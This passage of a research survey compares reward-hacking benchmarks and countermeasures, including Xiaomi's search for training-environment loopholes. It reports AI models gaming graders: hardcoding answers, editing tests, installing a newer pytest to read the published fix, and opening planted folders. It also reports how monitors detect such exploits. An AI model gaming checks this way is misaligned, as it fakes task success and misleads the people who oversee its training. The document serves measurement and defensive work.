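| RewardHackBench | 1,203 pairs of answers; 13 exploit patterns | Reward models |
| Reward Hacking Benchmark | Four families of multi-step tasks; six exploit categories | Behaviour |
| EvilGenie | 154 programming problems; mainly hardcoding and test editing | Behaviour, with a comparison of detectors |
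| djinn | About 750 programming problems; 26 exploit types | Behaviour |

djinn is the best starting point for a transfer matrix, because its separate graders let an experimenter open one loophole at a time and its secure grader can measure honest work. It would need some changes first. Near-duplicate types belong in the same group, and the hints in the problem descriptions should give less away. The choice of model matters as well, since the Qwen models that EleutherAI trained by reinforcement learning learned to exploit djinn's graders very slowly unless the prompt told them to. A countermeasure cannot show much effect on a model that hardly cheats. Yudelson and Ivanov may have a better starting point: they trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b in varied coding environments with loopholes, and both models then also exploited held-out environments with a different structure.

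The Reward Hacking Benchmark is more realistic, but its tasks leave several shortcuts open, and Thaman categorizes the exploits afterwards from the logs. It could serve as a final check on a countermeasure developed elsewhere. EvilGenie has become less useful because recent models rarely exploit it. Roth and colleagues tested four of them and found exploits in at most 2% of attempts, which leaves a countermeasure almost nothing to reduce. Gabor and colleagues, who created EvilGenie, warn that falling rates on a fixed set of problems could mean that models now use exploits only on harder tasks.

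TRACE could test the monitor in a countermeasure, though it cannot show whether a model would cheat. A developer could tune the monitor on some of TRACE's 54 exploit categories and see how well it detects the others. Even the best model, GPT-5.2, scored only 63% on a measure that balances missed exploits against false alarms, and 45% when it judged each session on its own. A language model wrote the sessions and people checked them, so they may be tidier than real ones.

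RewardHackBench already separates the patterns an edit targets from those it leaves out, but using it to measure behaviour would also require training a model against the edited reward model.

Three other suites could fill gaps. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants three families of shortcut in machine-learning tasks and found reward hacking in 57.1% of runs by seven agents, which is often enough to measure a reduction. *Terminal Wrench* collects the 331 tasks, out of 1,860, in which agents told to look for exploits found confirmed loopholes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* detects one exploit with certainty because it logs every access to a planted folder. Its rates are a lower bound because it misses any other exploit.

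No single suite can replace the matrix. Of the four models Roth and colleagues compared, glm-5.2 opened the planted folder most often but cheated least on ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the task. For the same reason, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, advises against pooling such rates into one figure. It recommends reporting what counts as one case, whether the model could inspect the tests or the scoring code, how many independent runs there were, how the researchers identified exploits, and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed.

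### Searching for loopholes before training

All these tests use known exploits. Xiaomi's report on *MiMo-V2.6* describes a search for unknown ones before the main reinforcement learning. In early experiments, its models had often looked up the published fix for a bug instead of working it out. For example, one model that was asked to repair the testing tool pytest installed a newer release and read the corrected code.

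Xiaomi's developers first cleaned the training environments. They removed build logs, leftover patches and compiled files that could reveal a solution, deleted each project's version history after the task's starting point, and restricted network access. They then gave the hack agent examples of the leaks they knew about. The agent tried those routes and searched for new ones, and the developers closed whatever it found and ran it again. Each round tended to expose further weaknesses, until the agent found none.

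Repeating the search matters because closing a known exploit can leave the same information accessible another way. Luo and colleagues at Scale AI found this when they repaired flawed benchmark tasks. Replaying the recorded exploit could not by itself show that a patch worked, so they also had agents attempt the repaired task from scratch. They cite another project that alternated between attacking and repairing graders, and cut the success rate of attacks on the KernelBench benchmark from 62% to zero.

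During MiMo-V2.6's reinforcement learning, confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of responses. This is a good result for the training run, but it is hard to tell from it how inclined the model is to cheat, because the figure reflects three measures at once. The cleaned environments offered fewer opportunities to cheat. A grader cut the reward for any confirmed exploit to zero. Before reinforcement learning, the developers had also trained the model on past cases of cheating, rewritten so that it recognises its faulty reasoning and returns to the task. Xiaomi reports that these examples improved the model's alignment, but closing loopholes can lower the exploit rate without making the model any less inclined to cheat.

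Xiaomi could separate these explanations by running the finished model in the environments as they were before the cleaning. If the model went back to reading newer releases, the cleaning had removed the opportunity to cheat but not the model's inclination to do so. If it did the repairs honestly, Xiaomi could train it further in those environments with the grader's correction switched off, to test how well its honesty holds up when cheating is rewarded again.
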